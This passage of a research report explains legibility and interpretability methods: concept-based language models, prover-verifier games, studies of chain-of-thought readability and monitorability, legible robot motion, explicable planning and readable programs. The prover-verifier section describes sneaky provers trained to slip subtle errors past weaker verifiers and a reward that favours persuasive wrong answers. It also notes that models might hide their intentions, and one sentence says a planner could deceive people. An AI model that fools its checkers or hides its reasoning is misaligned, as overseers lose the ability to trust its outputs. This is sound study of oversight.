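Leakage also remains a risk. Early in training, the program used the true labels in place of the model's own estimates, much as Koh and colleagues did. It later did so only half the time, and by the end not at all. The model has to learn to work without labels at some point, but its estimates can then carry hidden information that lowers the language-modelling loss. The concept loss discourages this, while the independence loss only compares named concepts with unnamed ones. Neither would necessarily reveal that the strength of "sports" also depends on gender. A direct test would check whether the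 exact strengths of the named concepts predict gender better than the true labels do.

The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main run, fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in a later stage of training, and rose to 2.86 after instruction training. By this measure, the instruction-trained model separates named from unnamed concepts less cleanly than the version before it.

Madsen and colleagues ran a two-phase study to find out whether the names in the library make sense to people. In the first phase, nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and tried to name the concept. The study covered 100 concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of the responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%.

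In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. The library's automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other people wrote averaged 3.50. Two kinds of decoy, taken from similar concepts, averaged 2.72 and 2.08. So the automatic names were at least as good as the human ones, but this phase covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts.

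The study tested whether names fit passages of text. It didn't test whether the variables inside Steerling encode what the names suggest, or whether people who see the concept contributions can predict the model's output or catch its mistakes. Madsen and colleagues assessed the match between names and variables by asking a language model whether the tokens each concept favours fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The training labels were also imperfect. On passages the labelling network had not seen, a language model rated the relevance of the network's labels at 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present.

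The library is fixed before training, so it contains only the concepts that tagging and clustering found in the sample, and 38% of it concerns science. An idea outside the library can affect the output only through the unnamed concepts, the residual, or leakage into a named concept. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed library is a first attempt and that most of its entries are topics.

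An explanation in terms of topics also covers only the last step of the computation. When Steerling solves an arithmetic problem, the contributions may show that "multiplication" made the answer more likely, but not how the model worked it out. The transformer that estimates the concepts is as hard to follow as any other of its size, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to explain every part of it. The circuits of Gao and colleagues do show each step of a computation, but only for very small tasks.

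### What the concepts cost

The main result that Madsen and colleagues report is that the concept module has a small, fixed cost that does not grow with the size of the model. They trained four kinds of model: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For several fixed amounts of computation, they tried four to six model sizes and found the one with the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve of the form

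lowest loss = a × computation^α

where a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as computation increases. For next-token models, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. According to these curves, a thousandfold increase in computation reduces the loss of a diffusion model by 31% without concepts and 39% with them.

The curve for models with concepts is steeper because the concept library is the same size in every model. It makes up about 89% of the smallest models but only 4% of Steerling, so the handicap it creates shrinks as the models grow. The steeper curve therefore doesn't mean that models with concepts will eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues recognise this and expect the true rate of improvement to be slower. Their experiments do support the more modest claim that the penalty for using concepts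 did not grow over a thousandfold range of computation.

Steerling used more computation than any model in those experiments. A more flexible curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, slightly better than the actual 2.72. The small models' interpretability measures also improved with computation. Steerling's coverage and the match between its names and tokens were slightly below the predictions. Its independence loss was at first lower than the predicted 2.16, but rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

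On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, which their developers had trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%, so Steerling's score was about 10% lower in relative terms. The range was wide:

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
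| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The gap grew after instruction training. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6%, and five comparable models averaged 45.4%. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of 2026, so the results are little help in estimating how much concepts would reduce a leading model's performance.

All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, which has a product based on Steerling. The company has released the model, so outside researchers can repeat the benchmarks and test for leakage. No one can tell from the benchmarks alone how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their training data, computation and design. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's weak scores to a shortage of mathematics and code in its data, and to a stage of training that hid too many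 tokens. To isolate the concepts' effect, someone would have to train a second 8-billion-parameter model in the same way but without the concept module.

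## Training language models to write solutions that readers can check

A person can check a language model's solution by reading the written steps, without looking inside the network, but training can make those steps harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, basing the reward only on the final answer. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

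People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate when the solutions were more heavily optimised. OpenAI's 2024 research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

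### Completeness and soundness

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game between two models. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, had introduced it for simpler tasks. The prover is a capable but untrusted model that writes solutions. The verifier is a weaker, trusted model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call the prover's solutions checkable if two properties hold:

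- **Completeness:** the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all of these solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Neither property is of much use alone, because a verifier can accept every correct solution by accepting everything, or be perfectly sound by rejecting everything. The words "of the same kind" also matter, because a verifier that withstands one family of models may fail against a stronger one.

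Real models can't meet either condition perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues therefore measured how often the prover was right, how well the verifier told correct solutions from incorrect ones, and how much training an attacker needed to find incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

### Why the verifier moves first

In a visual task that Anil and colleagues used, each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the verifier has to say whether the plus is the target colour. The verifier can process only part of the image, so the prover sends it a message about where to look. Training rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct.

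Suppose the prover chooses how to send messages first, and the verifier then learns the best response. Half the images have a plus of the target colour. If the messages are informative, the verifier might learn to give the right answer 99% probability on every image. The prover's loss is −ln(probability of "yes"), which is 0.01 on the "yes" images and 4.61 on the others, or 2.31 on average. If the messages are useless, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is 0.69 on every image. Training therefore pushes the prover towards useless messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

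Now suppose the verifier goes first and commits to answering "yes" only if it finds a plus of the target colour at the coordinates it receives. The prover's best response is to send the right coordinates whenever there is such a plus. If there isn't one, no message will get the verifier to answer "yes".

The verifier also has to choose its rule before it sees the image. Otherwise it could adopt the rule "always say yes" for an image whose answer is yes, and learn nothing about checking. Anil and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, the players have found a complete and sound way of checking exactly when neither can gain by changing its strategy. If both players choose at once, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring the messages and the prover gaining nothing by improving them.

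Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem for written solutions, but it assumes that the prover can produce any solution. In practice, both teams train the prover and the verifier in turn. This only approximates a game in which the verifier moves first.

Anil and colleagues tested the result by freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every image with the target plus and rejected every image without it. When they optimised the messages directly, it rejected 99% of the images without the target. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of them. (The paper's tables label these figures precision, but its text also calls them specificity, the share of "no" cases rejected, and only that reading fits the numbers.)

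### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family for school mathematics. In their main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. A single language model played either a helpful or a sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. Both roles earned reward for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be incorrect.

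For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score. A solution that is no better than average receives −1. A solution above the average receives its margin as a reward if it suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. With invented scores, two batches might look like this:

| Role | Final answer | Verifier score | Score minus average | Reward |
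|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Helpful | Wrong | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Helpful | Correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | 1.6 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | 1.2 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores 0.0 for being unconvincing, and it gets more for the wrong solution with a score of 1.0. This departs from the theorem, which requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't.

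Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theorem, but it worked worse than the one in the table. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles under it, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, a small classifier could hardly tell the two roles apart by the last round.

In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions from all the provers so far, to a separate set of problems. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, by minimising

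−ln σ(score of the correct solution − score of the wrong one)

where σ converts the difference into a probability that the verifier ranks the pair correctly. Suppose a sneaky solution scores 1.6 and the correct one scores 0.0. The probability is 0.17 and the loss is 1.78. If training changes the scores to −0.5 and 1.5, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The trick no longer works, and the sneaky prover has to find another. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the mixture of solutions that the verifier trains on changes.

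The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one, to a problem about selling lemonade, rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one was to a problem about two flatmates who had to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. It gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates needed four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error, and the final answer was that each flatmate paid $100 instead of $75.

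The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them, and these generally needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation, but some attacks kept working until round four against one with a thousandth.

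Choosing a verifier is much like choosing a reader standard. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. One solution from that run contained repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and changed a question about ages into one about dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also be responsible.

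### Whether people could check the solutions

To test the method on people, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds to judge each one, without scratch paper or a calculator. Contractors worked for at most four hours and got no feedback on whether their judgements were right. The solutions came from the original model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover after successive rounds.

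People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The original model had already trained on mathematics written by people, so the game preserved a readable style while the prover's accuracy rose. The paper plots human accuracy for each round but gives no percentages, so the size of the gain in human accuracy is uncertain.

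The analysis left out four contractors who did no better than chance. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a bank that needed to know what share of its officers could check the solutions would have to count such people among those who couldn't. The analysis also left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round, so human accuracy on the full set could differ.

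The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. This finding comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline more easily than learning, which should have made people better.

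In the same pilot, the team tested solutions from a simpler scheme that had no roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not clearly improve, so a verifier's robustness is weak evidence that people will find the solutions easier to check.

The method also requires problems with known answers, and training compares only the final answer with the known one. If a solution contains two errors that cancel out, training counts it as correct and teaches the verifier to accept it. The contractors, by contrast, had to judge the whole solution.

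### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues' paper shows them only in graphs, but OpenAI says that the game kept half the improvement from training for correctness alone. If both statements are right, the model solved about 40% of the problems before that training.

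A loss of 20 points in accuracy is far more than small decision trees usually lose on tabular data. But Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the loss, because the prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to present it. Someone solving a hard problem may try several approaches and skip obvious steps on scrap paper, then write a clean solution for other people. A model that must write the clean version from the start has less freedom to try different approaches. The researchers also note that an earlier version of the model trained only for correctness might have been more readable but somewhat less accurate, though they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop its training.

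### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a second model to turn rough reasoning into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze its weights. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing to a small verifier. In the sneaky role, it has to write a convincing solution for a wrong answer, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness so that the verifier has to accept the prover's correct solutions, but the prover no longer has to solve every problem. A model can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the others.

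They tested the method on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the joint game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the whole system's accuracy could hardly differ from the solver's. The important question is whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured over two rounds, but did not run a study with people.

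The comparison with the joint game probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two jobs. The joint game's prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. The experiment shows that separating the jobs can preserve a solver's accuracy, but not how much of the 20-point loss in the original study it would recover.

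Wrong answers are a bigger concern, because the solver got 43% of the problems wrong and the translator had to keep those answers. Kim and Lee point out in their proof that on these problems, even the faithful translator's objective is to get the verifier to accept something false.

The reward they used in practice doesn't fully prevent this. It standardises the verifier's scores within each batch of four rewrites. When the solver is wrong, a rewrite that scores above average gets a penalty equal to its standardised score, and one that scores below average gets a penalty of 2. No standardised score in a batch of four can exceed about 1.7, so a rewrite that makes the wrong answer look better than average always gets a smaller penalty than one that makes it look worse. Readers could get a well-presented argument for a false answer and have to rely on the verifier or their own checking to catch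 it.

A rewritten solution also doesn't have to show how the solver found its answer. Suppose the problem is to count the handshakes when ten people all shake hands with each other. The solver might list the pairs and count 45, or remember the number from a similar problem. The translator could write 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 in either case. Kim and Lee call the translator faithful because it gives the same answer as the solver, even though its text may not match the solver's computation.

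That may not matter in school mathematics, but a bank that used such a system for loan decisions should at least keep the solver's original text for auditors. Kirchner and colleagues favour separating the two texts partly because training the original reasoning to look good could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

### How readable current models' reasoning is

Many recent language models write a long passage of reasoning before their final answer. Developers usually train them with rewards for correct answers, so the experiment with school mathematics suggests that their reasoning might become hard to read. Early evidence seemed to confirm this. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on difficult science questions and used a language model to grade how illegible their reasoning was. Unlike the Claude models, several others, including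 DeepSeek-R1, sometimes mixed random words and foreign characters into their reasoning and then gave a clear final answer.

In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test of DeepSeek-R1 with a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. The share of responses that scored 7 or more, a range that includes complete gibberish, fell from about 20% to zero. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%, which suggests that the original hosting company had set the model up badly. Jose found this convincing and agreed that the original paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

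Some of Jose's results concern another model, QwQ, and may be less affected. When Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became unreadable and made the model answer, it gave 36% more wrong answers. The unreadable text may have been useful, but the cut also left the model with less reasoning overall. Across 100 attempts at each question, readable and unreadable reasoning led to correct answers about equally often.

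Training can also produce nonsensical reasoning when there is no fault in how the model is hosted. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that small models trained on mathematics in several ways reached high accuracy while their reasoning contained nonsensical tokens, especially when training used more randomness in choosing words.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning of five models was almost perfectly readable. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored their reasoning on hard tests of mathematics, science and abstract puzzles, giving each piece two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the answer. As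 percentages of the maximum, legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100%, and coverage from 95% to 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility and 98% for coverage.

To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged some of the reasoning. Putting it into code or an invented language sharply lowered the legibility score, and removing steps lowered the coverage score. A grader that detects such obvious damage may still miss text that is grammatical and complete but too dense for most people to follow. Emmons and colleagues did not have a group of people try to use the reasoning.

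Emmons and colleagues also included only reasoning that led to correct answers, to avoid confusing unreadable reasoning with a lack of ability. This makes sense when comparing models. But Kirchner and colleagues found that readers had the most trouble with solutions to problems the model often got wrong, and the scores leave out many of these solutions.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether small language models, rather than people, could use another model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They gave a small model the first part of the reasoning, asked it to finish the problem, and repeated this with progressively longer parts. The transfer utility of the model that wrote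 the reasoning is the small models' average accuracy over all these lengths.

Suppose small models get 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of problems right after reading a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of one model's reasoning. Its transfer utility is 70%. If another model's reasoning leads to 10%, 10%, 20% and 100%, its transfer utility is 35%, because most of the help comes at the end. Some of the results were as follows:

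| Model | Accuracy | Rank on transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The most accurate model ranked second to last in transfer utility, but the next most accurate models in the table did well. Overall, accuracy and transfer utility had a modest negative correlation of −0.39, so accurate models don't have to write unhelpful reasoning. Longer reasoning tended to help the small models more, which is evidence against using brevity as a proxy for legibility.

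How GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning rates depends heavily on the choice of reader. Emmons and colleagues asked whether the person posing the question could follow the reasoning, and the model scored nearly 100% for legibility and 97% for coverage. But its reasoning was among the least useful to models with only 1 to 4 billion parameters. Both results could occur if the reasoning skips steps that an expert would find obvious.

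Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, models with higher transfer utility wrote reasoning that was easier to judge, whether a larger model had planted the errors or the models had made the errors themselves. On logic puzzles with planted errors, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but no better detection of errors. In science, it made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for length, perhaps because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts. Clear steps may not be enough when a reader also needs outside knowledge.

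Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding models during training for transfer utility as well as correctness. A model could exploit this reward by stating the answer in its first sentence, since a small model could then copy it however much of the reasoning it was shown. They therefore propose a second measure, which is high when the points at which small models first succeed are spread evenly through the reasoning. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first on transfer utility but eighth on the second measure, while Gemma-3-27B rose from eighth to first.

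## Plans, programs, proofs and physical designs

A search for each kind of artefact needs a different score, because people have different tasks in the reader standard. Someone who reads a language model's reasoning usually wants to know whether the answer is right. Someone clearing a table beside a robot wants to know which cup it will take, and an engineer who inherits a program wants to be able to change it.

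### Movements that reveal their goal

In robotics, legibility means how early a movement reveals its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) contrasts it with predictability, which is how well a movement matches what people expect when they already know the goal. The two can conflict. If two cups stand close together, people expect the robot's hand to go straight to the one it will pick up, but for most of the way a straight path could lead to either cup. If the hand swings out to the right, people can tell early that it is heading for the right-hand cup.

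To score a path, the robot needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect efficient movement, and they give every path a cost, such as its length. If all goals are equally likely at the start, the probability that an observer gives to goal G, after seeing the hand reach point Q, is proportional to

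exp(cheapest cost from start to G − cost so far − cheapest cost from Q to G)

The sum in brackets is zero if the hand is on the lowest-cost path to G, and it falls below zero as the detour grows. Suppose the lowest-cost path to either cup has a cost of 10. The hand's motion so far has a cost of 6, and the rest will add at least 5 to reach the right cup or 7 to reach the left. The detour is 1 for the right cup and 3 for the left, so the observer gives the right cup a probability of 88%.

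The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement and gives more weight to the early part:

legibility = sum of P(true goal at time t) × (T − t) / sum of (T − t)

where T is the movement's duration. Take four moments with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the probabilities on a straight path are 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95, the score is 0.60. If they are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 on a curved path, it is 0.76. The search starts from the most efficient path and repeatedly shifts it slightly in the direction that raises the score. Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them clear, and this search arrives at the same trick without any instruction to exaggerate.

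Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people to test the theory. Some watched a slow video of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. They stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they were made. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the efficient ones, while random guessing would average 2.5. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

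Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The efficient path matched better for the dot, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A single model of what people expect will therefore be wrong for some of them.

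The formula also has a flaw that a search can exploit. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the modelled observer compares goals. The formula therefore doesn't penalize waste, and with two cups, the search can push the path further out without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, prevent this by capping the path's total cost at a value β.

To find a good cap, the researchers showed people a dot moving along one of seven paths, from the most efficient path to one with a cap of 320. In the 297 usable responses, paths with caps of 20 or more were clearly more legible than the efficient path. The average score peaked at a cap of 40 and then levelled off rather than clearly falling, which surprised the researchers. However, they noticed that people watching the most extreme paths either guessed at once or waited until the end.

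They therefore ran a follow-up in which 90 people saw only the first half of a path. People were more confident about the goal at a cap of 40 than at 320. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for this comparison, but its test statistic implies about 0.02, so the figure is probably a misprint.) At 320, people were also much more likely to suspect that the dot was heading for neither goal. The model did not include that possibility, so its score kept rising while real observers grew confused.

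Even with a cap, the method can't make every goal obvious early. If three cups stand in a row, any exaggeration on the way to the middle one points to one of its neighbours, so the straight path is the most legible. The search may also move the arm closer to an obstacle than people expect to separate the two goals, so a designer also needs a firm limit on how close the arm can get. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested such movements in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and reported better performance and more trust and comfort.

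### Plans that match expectations

People who give a robot a task already know its goal, but they may still be baffled by the steps it takes. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, imagine a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be cheapest if the robot can't easily move around. Explicable planning discourages such choices by minimising

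cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the person expects

This is a penalty, with α in place of λ. Suppose breaking the bulbs has a cost of 2 and a distance of 0.9, while switching off the lights has a cost of 5 and a distance of 0.1. The robot will switch off the lights only if α is above 3.75, so explicability can't replace a rule against breaking things.

The robot can't observe what the person expects, so Zhang and colleagues have people label each action in some example plans with the task it seems to serve, or leave it unlabeled if it makes no sense to them. A statistical model learns to predict these labels for new plans, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. In their example, a rover has to store one resource and observe two places. It drives to a resource, loads it, and then drives away from the storage area, which is unexpected but makes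 sense as a trip to observe something. When it drives straight back, the observer can't see why. She can name a purpose for three of these four actions, so the score so far is 75%.

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, instead start from a model of what the person thinks the robot can do, which a designer can often base on the norms of a factory or household. The computer works out the best plans under that model and measures how far the robot's plan is from the closest of them. One of the three measures is

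action distance = 1 − (actions in both plans) / (actions in either plan)

Suppose a self-driving car plans to signal, cut across and brake, while its passenger expects it to signal and drift across. The two plans contain four different actions and share only one, so the distance between them is 0.75. Two other distances measure differences in how each action makes the next one possible and in the situations the plans pass through. Kulkarni and colleagues ask people to mark each action in some plans as explicable or not, and fit a formula that predicts these marks from the three distances.

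The first few steps of a plan don't show how explicable the whole plan will be. If a car turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator, the share of explicable actions is 100% after two steps and 67% after three. A plan that starts badly may also improve. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore continue the search after it finds a first plan, covering all plans without loops up to a maximum cost. Their definition adds cost and distance, but in practice the program looks for the most explicable plan within the cost limit.

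Both teams also tested their methods with people and physical robots, and concluded that the methods work. But the methods optimise agreement with people's expectations, which may be mistaken. A car that changes lanes as gently as a human driver won't alarm its passenger, but she also won't learn that it can steer more sharply than she can, so she may be wrong about what it will do in an emergency. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe how a machine can instead change a person's expectations by explaining how it differs from what she believes. They add that a machine with a model of her beliefs could also use it to deceive her.

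### A readable rule for choosing solutions

Companies often solve the same kind of problem every day with new numbers, for example to plan deliveries or staff shifts. A computer can find the best plan each time, but workers may not see why today's plan differs from yesterday's. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, therefore search for a small decision tree that assigns a ready-made solution to each situation. The tree and the solutions have to suit each other, so the search chooses them together:

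minimise the total cost, over all past situations, of the solution that the tree assigns

Each tree must have a fixed number of questions, and these must be the same on every branch, so two questions lead to at most four solutions.

In their example, a company has to pick two of five projects, and the cost of each project varies. From ten past situations, the search finds this rule:

| | Project 3 costs 6 or less | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
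|---|---|---|
| Project 2 costs 5.5 or less | Choose 2 and 3 | Choose 2 and 5 |
| Project 2 costs more than 5.5 | Choose 3 and 5 | Choose 1 and 5 |

Over the ten situations, the projects chosen by this rule cost 63 in total. The cheapest pair for each situation would cost 53 in total, and the best fixed pair, projects 3 and 5, would cost 93. The rule therefore achieves three-quarters of the possible saving over the fixed pair. It selects the cheapest pair in six situations, and in the worst case its choice costs 4 more than the cheapest pair.

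Goerigk and Hartisch used the same scale for larger problems, with 0% for the best fixed solution and 100% for the best solution in each situation. They generated artificial road networks and compared their trees with a method that was also limited to a few routes but could assign them to situations in any way. With four routes and enough training data, the trees scored about three percentage points lower on new situations. The comparison method had only as much computing time as the tree search needed, which may have made the gap look smaller than it is.

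The trees in this comparison came from a greedy search. In a separate test with 20 situations and four solutions, an exact search took roughly 100 times as long. It did about five points better on the training data, but the gap was smaller on new data.

The results on real traffic were less impressive. The researchers took 4,363 snapshots of traffic in Chicago over 46 days and used half of them to search for rules for choosing between routes. On the other half, rules with four routes scored 17.6%. Rules that could use only the day and the time scored 2.7%, so a rule such as "before 7 am, take this route", which would be the easiest to remember, is almost useless here. The better rules mostly depended on traffic on particular roads, often along the shore of Lake Michigan, so a driver would need live data to apply them. The researchers did not compare the rules with an unrestricted choice of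 routes on the Chicago data, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from keeping the rules readable.

A worker can use such a tree to predict which plan the company will follow tomorrow, but the tree doesn't show why that plan is good. Goerigk and Hartisch did not test their rules on people, but they recommend that someone do so. They also suggest searching for a single solution that is itself simple. For example, a driver may prefer a route with few turns on major roads to one that is a minute faster.

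### Programs

A program can itself be readable, because programming languages were designed for people to read. Juliano's standard is that "an engineer of reasonable skill", a figure close to the skilled person of patent law, must be able to understand and modify the code. He expected the first programs produced by search to fail this standard, and gives an example listing in which every function name is a string of random letters and digits. He thinks the search would have to use familiar algorithms and write comments as well as choose better names, and he warns that legible code is often longer than the shortest code that works.

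Language models have made this much easier, because they learned to program from code that people wrote. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes FunSearch, which repeatedly shows a language model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one. One problem was to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. The language model wrote a function that gave each point a priority, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line of three. The score was the size of the resulting set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

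Readability was not part of that score, but among programs with the same results, FunSearch favored shorter ones by showing them to the language model more often. The researchers could read some of the functions well enough to learn from them. In a related problem, they noticed that one function treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the search to symmetric sets and found better ones. This is the kind of reuse described earlier as the most demanding sign of understanding, although the readers were specialists.

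AlphaEvolve, a successor that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in 2025, can rewrite whole files of code. One of its results is a formula that Google uses to decide which machine should run a job:

suitability = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that would use 20% of both gets a suitability of −2.4, while one that would use 10% of the processor and 40% of the memory gets −4.75. An engineer can see that the last two terms favour balanced use, so that machines don't run out of memory while their processors are idle. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. They chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can interpret and debug it. But like the formulas from symbolic regression, it is short without showing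 why this particular sum works better than similar ones.

Readable code can also produce an unreadable result. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method and 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm applied repeatedly. It did this by improving the code of a search procedure, which produced the multiplication method as a large table of coefficients. An engineer could understand every line of the search code without learning why 48 multiplications are enough.

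In these examples, readability came mostly from the language model's habits and from short functions. Designers can also ask for it directly. AlphaEvolve lets them add a language model's grade for qualities such as simplicity to each program's score. Singh and colleagues made readability to GPT-4o one of the two scores in their search.

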